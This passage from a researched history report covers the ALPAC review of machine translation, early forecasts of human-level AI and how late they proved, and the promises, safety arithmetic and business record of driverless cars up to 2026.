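| Earth sciences, unedited machine output | 16% lower | 21% lower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited machine output | 5% lower | 11% lower | 23% lower |

Editing removed most of the errors but recovered only about half of the lost speed, and in the earth sciences it hardly improved comprehension. ALPAC attributed much of the trouble to unnatural word order and constructions, which editors tend to leave in place when they correct one word at a time.

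ALPAC also asked seven editors to rank ten translations by readability, five from the Joint Publications Research Service and five from the Air Force. The Research Service's translations averaged 470 points out of a possible 700. The Air Force's four edited machine translations averaged 355, and its fifth translation, a rough draft by a human translator, had the lowest score, 80. ALPAC's significance test on the two sets of five was inconclusive.

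The committee printed unedited output from four systems next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and the older sentences read better. The Air Force system, translating a Russian article on space biology, turned "cells of different tissues" into "cages of different fabrics", because Russian has one word for both cell and cage and another for both tissue and fabric. The system at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". Another system avoided such mistakes by printing every alternative, such as "tissues/cloth", and leaving the choice to the reader.

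ALPAC also found that the government did not need machine translation. The US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service used about 300 of its 4,000 translators in an average month, and scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and had spent some $20 million over ten years trying to automate it.

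The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, by which it meant translation that no person had to edit. It recommended supporting practical aids for human translators and computational linguistics as a science, for which Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. At a West German military translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a list of the technical terms in each text with their German equivalents. In a trial with four translators, those without the list took 66% longer on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors.

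### How far funding fell

Government support was already falling before the ALPAC report. Air Force spending on machine translation research dropped from $2.0 million in fiscal 1964 to $680,000 in fiscal 1965. Hutchins (1996) adds that the projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended by 1964, and that Georgetown received no money after 1963.

After the ALPAC report, almost all other American machine translation projects ended too. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. According to Slocum (1985), who later ran the Texas project, three government-funded projects were left by 1973 and none by late 1975. The government followed ALPAC's advice to cut machine translation funding, but it did not follow the advice to support long-term research in computational linguistics, where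 funding also fell.

Hutchins's main criticism is that ALPAC considered only translation from Russian into English for American officials and scientists. English was already the language of about three quarters of the physics papers in one survey, so American scientists needed translation less than most. A European institution with four official languages, or a company selling machinery abroad, needed it much more. ALPAC could answer that three American agencies had asked it to advise them on their own needs. But readers took its verdict as a general one, and Hutchins writes that for years an interest in machine translation was almost shameful.

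He also thinks that it was unfair to compare general-purpose systems with a demonstration built around a few chosen sentences, and that ALPAC overstated the cost of the research. Much of the Air Force money probably went into computer equipment, and the true cost may have been $12 or $13 million.

### The waiting years

Machine translation continued where people could tolerate its errors. Peter Toma, a programmer who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, developed the system that became Systran, and the US Air Force installed it in 1970 to translate Russian. The European Commission adopted it in 1976 because its translators could not keep up with the growing number of documents. Users accepted crude output when they wanted the gist quickly, and human translators corrected it when the text had to be good.

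Also in 1976, Meteo, a system developed at Montreal University, began translating Canadian weather reports. It succeeded for much the same reason as the 1954 demonstration, because it needed only a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, but this time those limits were a normal feature of the texts people needed translated.

Through the 1980s companies in Japan, North America and Europe sold translation software for particular languages and kinds of text. Linguists still wrote the rules and dictionaries by hand. At the end of the decade a group at IBM published results from a system with no grammar rules at all. It learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Given a French sentence F, the program looked for the English sentence E with the highest value of

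P(E) × P(F | E)

The first term is the probability that someone would write E in English, which the program estimated from a large amount of English text. The second is the probability that F would be its French version, which it estimated from the paired texts. Bar-Hillel's 1960 paper had criticized relying too much on statistics, understandably, since the necessary texts hardly existed in computer-readable form.

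By the late 1990s people could translate web pages for free through sites such as AltaVista. In 2016 Google began replacing its statistical system, which translated short phrases and joined them together, with a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of numerical settings. The neural network used the whole sentence when it chose each word. Google's researchers reported that it made 60% fewer errors on average in a test with simple, isolated sentences. Large language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next word in very large collections of text, later turned out to translate well too and can take a whole document into account.

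### How good it is now

In 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed that their system had matched professional translators on Chinese news, because people who rated single sentences in English found no reliable difference. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk then showed that raters preferred the human translations more strongly when they read whole documents, where names and pronouns have to stay consistent between sentences.

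The 2024 report on the main annual evaluation of translation systems was subtitled *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. In 2025 the organisers chose harder texts and called for an end to testing on easy ones. Quality is still much lower for languages with little written text online, and literary style remains a weakness. Errors have also become harder to spot. A reader can tell that "cages of different fabrics" is a mistake, but may not notice the wrong dose in a fluent sentence. American health regulations issued in 2024 require a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical texts, such as those on which a patient's rights or treatment depend.

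### How late was it?

Dostert's window closed in 1959, so the slips below count from that year.

| Threshold | Arrival | Slip |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists regularly use unedited output to get the gist of Russian texts | 1963, at Euratom | 4 years |
| Institutions routinely use it in several languages, and correct or tolerate the errors | 1976, with Systran and Meteo | 17 years |
| Anyone can get a rough translation on the web | about 1997 | 38 years |
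| Raters find no difference from professional work on single news sentences | 2018, disputed | 59 years |
| Unedited output is as dependable as a professional's on any subject | not yet | at least 67 years |

The 1976 row best matches Dostert's forecast, which covered important areas in several languages rather than every kind of text. By his own standard, the technology took 22 years instead of three to five. The *Christian Science Monitor*'s version of the forecast belongs near the bottom of the table. Dostert's IBM colleague Cuthbert Hurd made a more accurate forecast, expecting a special-purpose translating computer within three to five years. The Air Force had one in full operation in February 1964, five years late, although people still had to edit its output.

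### Translators' work and pay

*History and Present State of Machine Translation* describes how many researchers in the 1950s assumed that translators would lose their jobs and so largely ignored their expertise. The threat took about sixty years to become serious. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American regions with higher and lower use of Google Translate and estimated that, without it, employers would have created about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. Most of that period came before ChatGPT. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of the translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Members who had lost work may have been more likely to reply, so these shares could be too high.

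The occupation has not disappeared. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of interpreters and translators would grow by about 2% between 2023 and 2033, though that includes people who interpret speech in courts and hospitals. Many translators now correct machine output, which usually pays less per word than translating from scratch. Similarly, in ALPAC's experiment, editing took as long as translating, but people were willing to do it for less.

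### Was ALPAC right, and what did the gap cost?

ALPAC's evidence on cost and quality was sound for the system it examined. Its forecast that there was no prospect of useful machine translation was right if "useful" means good enough to publish without editing, but already wrong at the time if it means useful to somebody. Fifty years passed before anyone credibly claimed to have produced translations that could be published unedited. However, Troike (1976) notes in *The Future of MT* that scientists at Oak Ridge and Euratom preferred machine translation to human translation when they had the choice, presumably because it was quicker.

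Troike still called the cut in funding timely, because the existing projects had already achieved most of what was then possible. That is probably the best defence of ALPAC. The methods that eventually worked needed large collections of translated text and far more computing power than existed in 1966, and more money for handwritten rules would not have produced either. IBM made the decisive change of method around 1990, even though the US government had lost interest.

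The loss was mainly in people and continuity, since even by ALPAC's estimate the research had cost only about $2 million a year. In *Later Years*, Slocum recalls that when the University of Texas hired him in 1979 to direct its machine translation project, he was well trained in language processing but knew virtually nothing about machine translation. Troike found that the systems still producing thousands of translations a year in 1976 depended on research nearly twenty years old. Hutchins says that American work on other languages suffered for two decades while Europe and Japan moved ahead.

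## Early forecasts of human-level AI

Several of the people who founded artificial intelligence in the 1950s expected machines to match the human mind at almost everything, and a few gave dates.

The most specific forecasts come from Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the text of a banquet speech that Herbert Simon gave on 14 November 1957 to a society of operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve business and military decisions. Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, had prepared it with the computer scientist Allen Newell. They expected four things within ten years:

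1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. Critics would find considerable aesthetic value in music written by a computer.
4. Psychologists would state most of their theories as computer programs, or as descriptions of how such programs behave.

They also said machines would be able to handle the whole range of problems that people can, but gave no date more specific than "a visible future".

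### How the four forecasts turned out

Simon and Newell's ten-year chess forecast is the easiest to score. It expired in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, 30 years late. The official title was not at stake, but Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, accepted the match because most people thought Kasparov was the best player alive. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess.

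For the theorem, Sullivan's nearest match was a 1996 proof by software at Argonne National Laboratory, which settled an algebra problem that the mathematician Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. The program found the proof, but a person had thought of the theorem. The part of the forecast about proof therefore came true 29 years late, and the part about discovery had still not come true.

The music forecast has no agreed threshold for success. In the same speech, Simon reported that a competent judge had found the music of ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, aesthetically interesting. By a loose standard, the forecast had nearly come true when he made it, yet forty years later Sullivan could not think of music that clearly met it.

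Psychologists did not state most of their theories as programs by 1967, and they still do not. Simon had an unusually broad idea of what would count as a theory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote his view that programs simulating human thought are psychological theories with the same standing as the equations of physics, and say that almost anyone else would find this a bold claim. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the speech but cuts the fourth forecast off at "qualitative statements", and almost any theory would satisfy that shortened version.

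A year after Deep Blue's victory, the computer scientist William Rapaport exchanged emails with Simon about the forecasts (Rapaport and Simon 1998). Rapaport wanted a citation for the chess forecast. Simon supplied it and added that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. This is hard to accept for the dates, but easier to defend if he meant the list of things computers would eventually do.

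### "Any work a man can do"

Herbert Simon's best-known forecast was that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old AI forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980.

Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. He listed work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving, and services that depend on meeting people face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the predictions in Simon's 1960 essay about the workplace of 1985 held up remarkably well.

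Comparative advantage depends on who is relatively better at a job, though, so people can have one even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a clerk and drives a digger twice as fast as a driver. While machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them for the accounts and leave the diggers to people. The context therefore softens Simon's forecast about jobs but not his claim about what machines could technically do, which is at least 46 years late.

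### Minsky, Good and the *Life* article

Marvin Minsky of MIT, another founder of the field, cautiously forecast in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was then 33, and he died in 2016. In 1967 he went further and wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", with few areas of intellect left to people alone. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that period ended between 1992 and 1997. The threshold is loose enough that someone could argue today's systems meet it, but the forecast would still have been more than 25 years late.

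The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky probably isn't his. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The quoted forecast said the machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach the level of a genius within months. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal.

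Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe Minsky. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that the article described demonstrations its author never saw and contained invented quotations. The article claimed that the robot could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". It also reported that other researchers wanted fifteen years rather than eight, but that remark comes from the same unreliable article. Minsky later said that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who thought human-level AI could take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying so before 1977, so what Minsky expected in 1970 remains unclear.

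The British mathematician I. J. Good is less famous, but his forecasts are easier to score because he gave numbers and revised them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a window from 1972 to 1989. This assumed that it would happen within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 his estimate was 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970, his central date therefore moved 16 years later, a drift of two years per year.

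| Forecast | Latest date allowed | Arrival | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years |
| Important new theorem (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | 1996 for the proof alone | at least 29 years |
| Music that critics value (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | no agreed threshold | none can be given |
| Most psychological theories as programs (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | not yet | at least 59 years |
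| Any work a man can do (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | not yet | at least 46 years |
| Machine intelligence explosion (Good, 1962) | 1978 | not yet | at least 48 years |
| AI "substantially solved" (Minsky, 1967) | 1997 | arguable | more than 25 years |
| Far beyond any human intellect (Good, 1970) | 2004 | not yet | at least 22 years |

### Why the dates looked reasonable

In 1957 Simon could point to several working programs. He, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written one that proved theorems in logic. The number of possible sequences of steps grows too fast to try them all, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising steps without guaranteeing success. Another computer had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another played a fair game of checkers, and a manufacturer had one that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. Simon warned his audience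 that there were still very few successful examples.

Minsky admitted around 1960 that AI's achievements were modest. In a passage that the blog Afflictor reposted, he described machines proving "theorems of rather undistinguished character" and occasionally beating their designers at games. He still expected intelligent problem-solving machines to strongly influence the coming era.

These programs seemed to have got past the difficult part of building human-level AI because they could prove theorems and play chess, which take effort even for clever people. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck, which says the first researchers thought that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought, a belief that Deep Blue's victory disproved.

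In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the inventor of information theory, proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College studying how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They hoped for a significant advance on at least one of these problems. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) tries to judge this founding plan for the field without hindsight. The four men had built working machines or theories before, knew that exhaustive search was inefficient and split the work into sensible parts. The paper concludes that, on the evidence available at the time, theirs was probably the most reliable forecast anyone could have found, although it was wildly wrong.

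The founders had no evidence of how much mental work people do without noticing it. Understanding a sentence or recognising a face feels easy because the brain does it automatically, but such tasks proved much harder for computers than algebra. Armstrong and colleagues add that the founders had an informal grasp of ideas such as "concept" and "abstraction", captured part of each in a formal model, and assumed that the rest would follow. The machine translation researchers Bar-Hillel described made much the same mistake when they assumed that a short list of remaining ambiguities would take little work to resolve.

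The forecasters should have worried more about hardware. The IBM 701, which had translated Dostert's Russian sentences, had about nine kilobytes of memory. Expecting human-level AI from such computers meant assuming that the brain wastes nearly all of its processing. In 1961 Minsky thought the later IBM 704, with more memory, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704.

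According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell, one of the optimists, spent more and more of his time after the first programs on the limitations that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind.

### The sceptics

Not everyone in computing shared the optimism. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the future chairman of ALPAC, that Pierce's general picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce answered that he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered bets on what the IBM 704 would eventually do, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait.

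Shannon, an organiser of the Dartmouth meeting, thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which a whole group of components shares the work and no single one has an easily described job. This is a fair description of the neural networks behind current AI. But in 1963 he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two, and he put machines smarter than people "a long way in the future".

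The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed criticism of these forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He argued that the difficulty arose because programs of the time had no equivalent to what people do without thinking, such as using context to interpret an ambiguous sentence.

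Dreyfus was right about the programs of the 1960s, and for the right reasons, but he mistook their limits for the limits of computers. He thought digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do, in which case nothing more could be done directly towards intelligent machines, which would in the long run need something other than digital computers. The systems that eventually handled ambiguity and context run on digital computers. Muehlhauser defends him partly by noting that elsewhere in Dreyfus's report, "digital computer" clearly means a computer programmed with the hand-written symbolic rules of the day. If Dreyfus meant that throughout, his forecast has held up very well.

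It is harder to say whether a reader in 1965 could have known that Dreyfus was right. Muehlhauser thinks he would have found Dreyfus's report compelling. Armstrong and colleagues think readers had good grounds for doubt, since Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing who was contradicting the people who built the machines. His insulting tone also hurt his case. AI researchers barely answered his arguments, and often misrepresented them when they did.

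In 1973 the British mathematician Sir James Lighthill reviewed AI for the public body that funded science, and his review influenced budgets. He argued that AI methods worked on small puzzles but failed on realistic problems, because the number of combinations to search explodes as a problem grows. He saw a future for industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but little in the research on general-purpose robots that was supposed to connect them. His objection about combinations was correct and explains much of the disappointment of the 1970s. But he underrated the chance that a general method might get around this limit, as learning from large amounts of data later did.

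### What happened to the money

The British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities on the basis of Lighthill's report. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also cut AI spending at about this time, after Congress required it to fund work with a military purpose. Many histories call the result the first "AI winter".

Other accounts differ. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who described roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years in which the promise of applications kept total funding up. Danny Hillis, who first visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, remembered it growing explosively. He noticed the pessimism only a few years later, when researchers had found that their simple demonstrations did not scale.

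The cuts affected some fields more than others. Machine translation had already lost most of its American funding, and funding for neural networks shrank to almost nothing after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things. Funders in the 1970s thus abandoned the approach that eventually led to today's AI, while continuing to fund others that did not.

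### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The revival of the 1980s rested on the narrower promise of expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge of one subject as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. The first commercial success, R1, checked and completed customers' orders for the computer maker DEC, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 such systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving about $10 million a year, an average of $100,000 for each working system. R1 was therefore exceptional, but it was the widely cited example. Sales of AI products grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

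Japan's government announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 and spent roughly $400 million on it from 1982 to 1992. The project aimed to build computers that used many processors at once to draw logical conclusions very quickly, which would let them understand speech, answer questions and translate. In response, American companies formed a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

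The Japanese engineers did build parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly. Few people wanted them, because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap, and the machines' speed had not produced the hoped-for abilities in speech and language. In 1992 the government offered the project's software free to anyone.

Several American companies made the same kind of bet by selling Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. Their business depended on customers continuing to build AI programs that needed special hardware. The market collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same programs, and Symbolics, the best-known maker, went bankrupt in 1993. Expert systems lasted longer. Companies kept the profitable ones, but the rules were expensive to update and failed on cases their developers had not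 foreseen, so many firms that had promised more went out of business.

The AI boom of the 1980s was not a second failed forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser found only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all of which extrapolated computing power to the estimated capacity of the brain. Veterans of the field also warned against the boom while it was happening. At a 1984 panel, the researcher Drew McDermott urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI winter". Two years earlier, Patrick Winston of MIT had worried that romantic expectations would lead to another great disappointment.

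### Studies of the record

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to measure forecasts of human-level AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median of a survey.

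The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, a range given in 34 of the 95 predictions. If forecasters in every decade name the same horizon, the field has a drift of 1, even if no individual ever changes a date. The predictions also disagreed widely, often by fifty years. They gave little support to a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

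Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to be bad at forecasting human-level AI. People develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever received that feedback. They also distinguish progress by "grind", where more work and money reliably bring the goal closer, from progress that needs new insights, which nobody can schedule. A forecast based on the growth of computing power assumes that only grind remains, and many such forecasts were made without any argument for this assumption.

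Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts gave almost identical answers. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had taken a column headed "expert authority" to mean that the forecaster was an expert. The column recorded how the forecaster had reached the date, and it covered experts who gave no reasons as well as outsiders who relied on experts. As a result, five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted in both groups. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, was counted as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert.

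Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by who had made them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. People who had chosen to work on general AI were the most optimistic, as their choice of career would suggest. Other AI researchers were about half as likely to expect human-level AI within 10 to 25 years. After the correction, that range is still popular, except among people outside the field. The corrected data no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference, but they don't show that experts are more accurate.

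Another of the 2012 findings is only weak evidence that recent forecasters were repeating old errors. Armstrong and Sotala suspected this because the 15 forecasts that had already failed had much the same horizons as the rest. But few forecasts with long horizons had come due by 2012, and 15 cases are too few to show much.

The collection is also a poor sample of what researchers believed. Muehlhauser counted 65 forecasts by individuals, of which 46 came from three sources: the first AI scientists made five, a close-knit group of futurists made 18 in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012 produced 23. Most early papers on AI gave no date, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to say so.

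In the earliest survey, in 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first two groups were wrong, since the 50 years ended in 2022, but the largest group may yet be right. Summarizing the survey by its median, as the 2012 method does, hides that group's forecast.

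Muehlhauser concludes that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, that some but not all of the leading researchers shared it, and that later writers have exaggerated it. He guesses that he might well have believed people like Simon and Minsky at the time if he had read for fewer than 15 hours, mostly in their company, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits this is only a guess, because he read Dreyfus already knowing how the next fifty years went.

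## Driverless cars promised for about 2020

Driverless cars resemble today's AI more than the other late technologies do, because their software learns from examples and private companies paid for most of the development. Google started its project in 2009 with engineers who had built robot cars for DARPA competitions. A driverless car senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Neural networks identify vehicles, people and signs, and other software predicts how the vehicles and people will move and chooses a path. In 2010 Google's cars completed ten California routes of about 100 miles each without a person taking over.

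### The promises

Between 2012 and 2017, technology companies and carmakers promised that driverless cars would arrive between 2017 and 2021. They variously promised cars that would operate without a driver in at least one place, cars that could do so anywhere, cars on sale to the public, or wide use.

| Date | Who | Promise | Threshold | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | somewhere | 2017 |
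| August 2013 | Nissan | Several affordable self-driving models | on sale | 2020 |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | anywhere | 2017 |
| July 2016 | BMW, with Intel and Mobileye | Fully automated cars in series production | on sale | 2021 |
| August 2016 | Ford | Large numbers of taxis without steering wheels or pedals | somewhere | 2021 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | wide use | 2021 |
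| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | somewhere | 2019 |

Several of these were company targets, but Musk's was a forecast, and he kept revising it. In April 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. His predicted date had slipped by three years in a little over three years, or about 0.9 years per year.

Some people in the industry were much more cautious. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in March 2016 that driverless cars might take three years or thirty, and that both estimates were partly right, because the cars would come first to places with easy roads and good weather. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said that nobody was close to a car that could drive itself everywhere.

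### Why the demonstrations misled

Ordinary driving makes up nearly all of the miles, so a system that learns from examples soon handles it well. The hard part, as with the ambiguous words that Bar-Hillel described in machine translation, is the many remaining situations that are each rare. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, according to the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). Over that distance, the cars would have met a once-in-a-million-miles situation about once, which gives a program very little to learn from.

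A flawless demonstration is also weak evidence of safety. The ten routes of 2010 totaled about 1,000 miles, while American drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles. A car that crashed a hundred times as often would still drive 1,000 miles without a crash 83% of the time.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software kept changing how it classified her, and that its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator, who was supposed to take over in such cases, was not watching the road.

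Waymo, as Google's project has been called since 2016, is still finding situations its cars handle badly. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes cars that passed stopped school buses, entered flooded streets and shut down during a power cut. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways because its cars had failed to recognise construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways at the end of July. In November three of its taxis drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways, noting that this had happened after Waymo's corrections.

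### The arithmetic of reliability

In 2013 Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock asked how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly. If p is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

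With p = 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 275 million miles without a death, and even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

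Google's 1.3 million miles without a death provided almost no evidence about how deadly its cars were. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had an 87% chance of driving that far without a death.

Proving that a fleet is safer takes longer still. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Their formula gives about 1.1 billion miles for a fleet that halves the death rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% reduction in injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before launch, and would need other methods, such as simulation and pilot services.

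Simulation has become a large part of developing driverless cars. Baidu, the Chinese search company that runs the Apollo Go taxi service, says its newest simulator can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. That is about as much as a test car covers in three years. A simulator can repeat a rare situation thousands of times, but its designers first have to know about the situation or find a way to generate it.

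Waymo has since driven enough miles for Kalra and Paddock's numbers to be useful. According to Waymo, its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million in the last three months. At least two people have died in crashes involving these cars, though in both crashes another vehicle ran into the Waymo. At the 2013 national rate, 270 million miles would bring about three deaths, so the death count isn't yet enough to tell whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

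The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. These are company figures, but they rest on federally required crash reports, and the method has been peer-reviewed. One debatable step is raising the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 73%. The reduction is smaller for rear-end collisions, at 48%. The results are a poor guide to safety on freeways or in snow, because the human benchmarks exclude freeways and the cities in the comparison get no significant snow.

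### The companies that gave up

Uber sold its driverless unit to Aurora, a start-up, in December 2020. Investors had valued the unit at $7.25 billion in April 2019. Uber received shares in Aurora but had to invest $400 million in the company. Lyft sold its driverless unit to a Toyota subsidiary a few months later for $550 million.

Ford promised $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI in 2017. Volkswagen later joined as an equal partner in a deal that valued Argo at more than $7 billion. The two carmakers closed Argo in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself.

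General Motors stayed in the business longer and lost more. It bought Cruise in 2016, and by 2021 investors, including Honda, SoftBank and Microsoft, valued the company at about $30 billion. Cruise carried paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit that month. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

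### The companies that stayed

In October 2024, two months before GM gave up, Waymo raised $5.6 billion from its owner, Alphabet, and outside investors. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. As of November 2026 it operates in 15 American cities, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

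Waymo's growth in California, its largest market, has become uneven. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to count 1.53 million rides in September 2026, up 50% on a year earlier. But rides in the third quarter were 3% below the second, probably in part because of the freeway pause. Nearly half of the miles Waymo's cars drove that quarter were without a passenger. The cars also still need human help, which remote staff gave 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles.

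Baidu (2026) reports that its Apollo Go service has reached 30 cities, including London and Hong Kong, where it is still testing. Its cars had covered more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by the end of October, some of them with a safety operator on board. A year earlier Baidu had reported 3.1 million driverless rides in a quarter, but its latest results give no ride total, only growth in Shenzhen of about 170% over the previous quarter. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) reports that Robin Li, Baidu's head, put the safety record at about ten times that of human drivers. Baidu's quarterly results give no crash rates to check his claim against.

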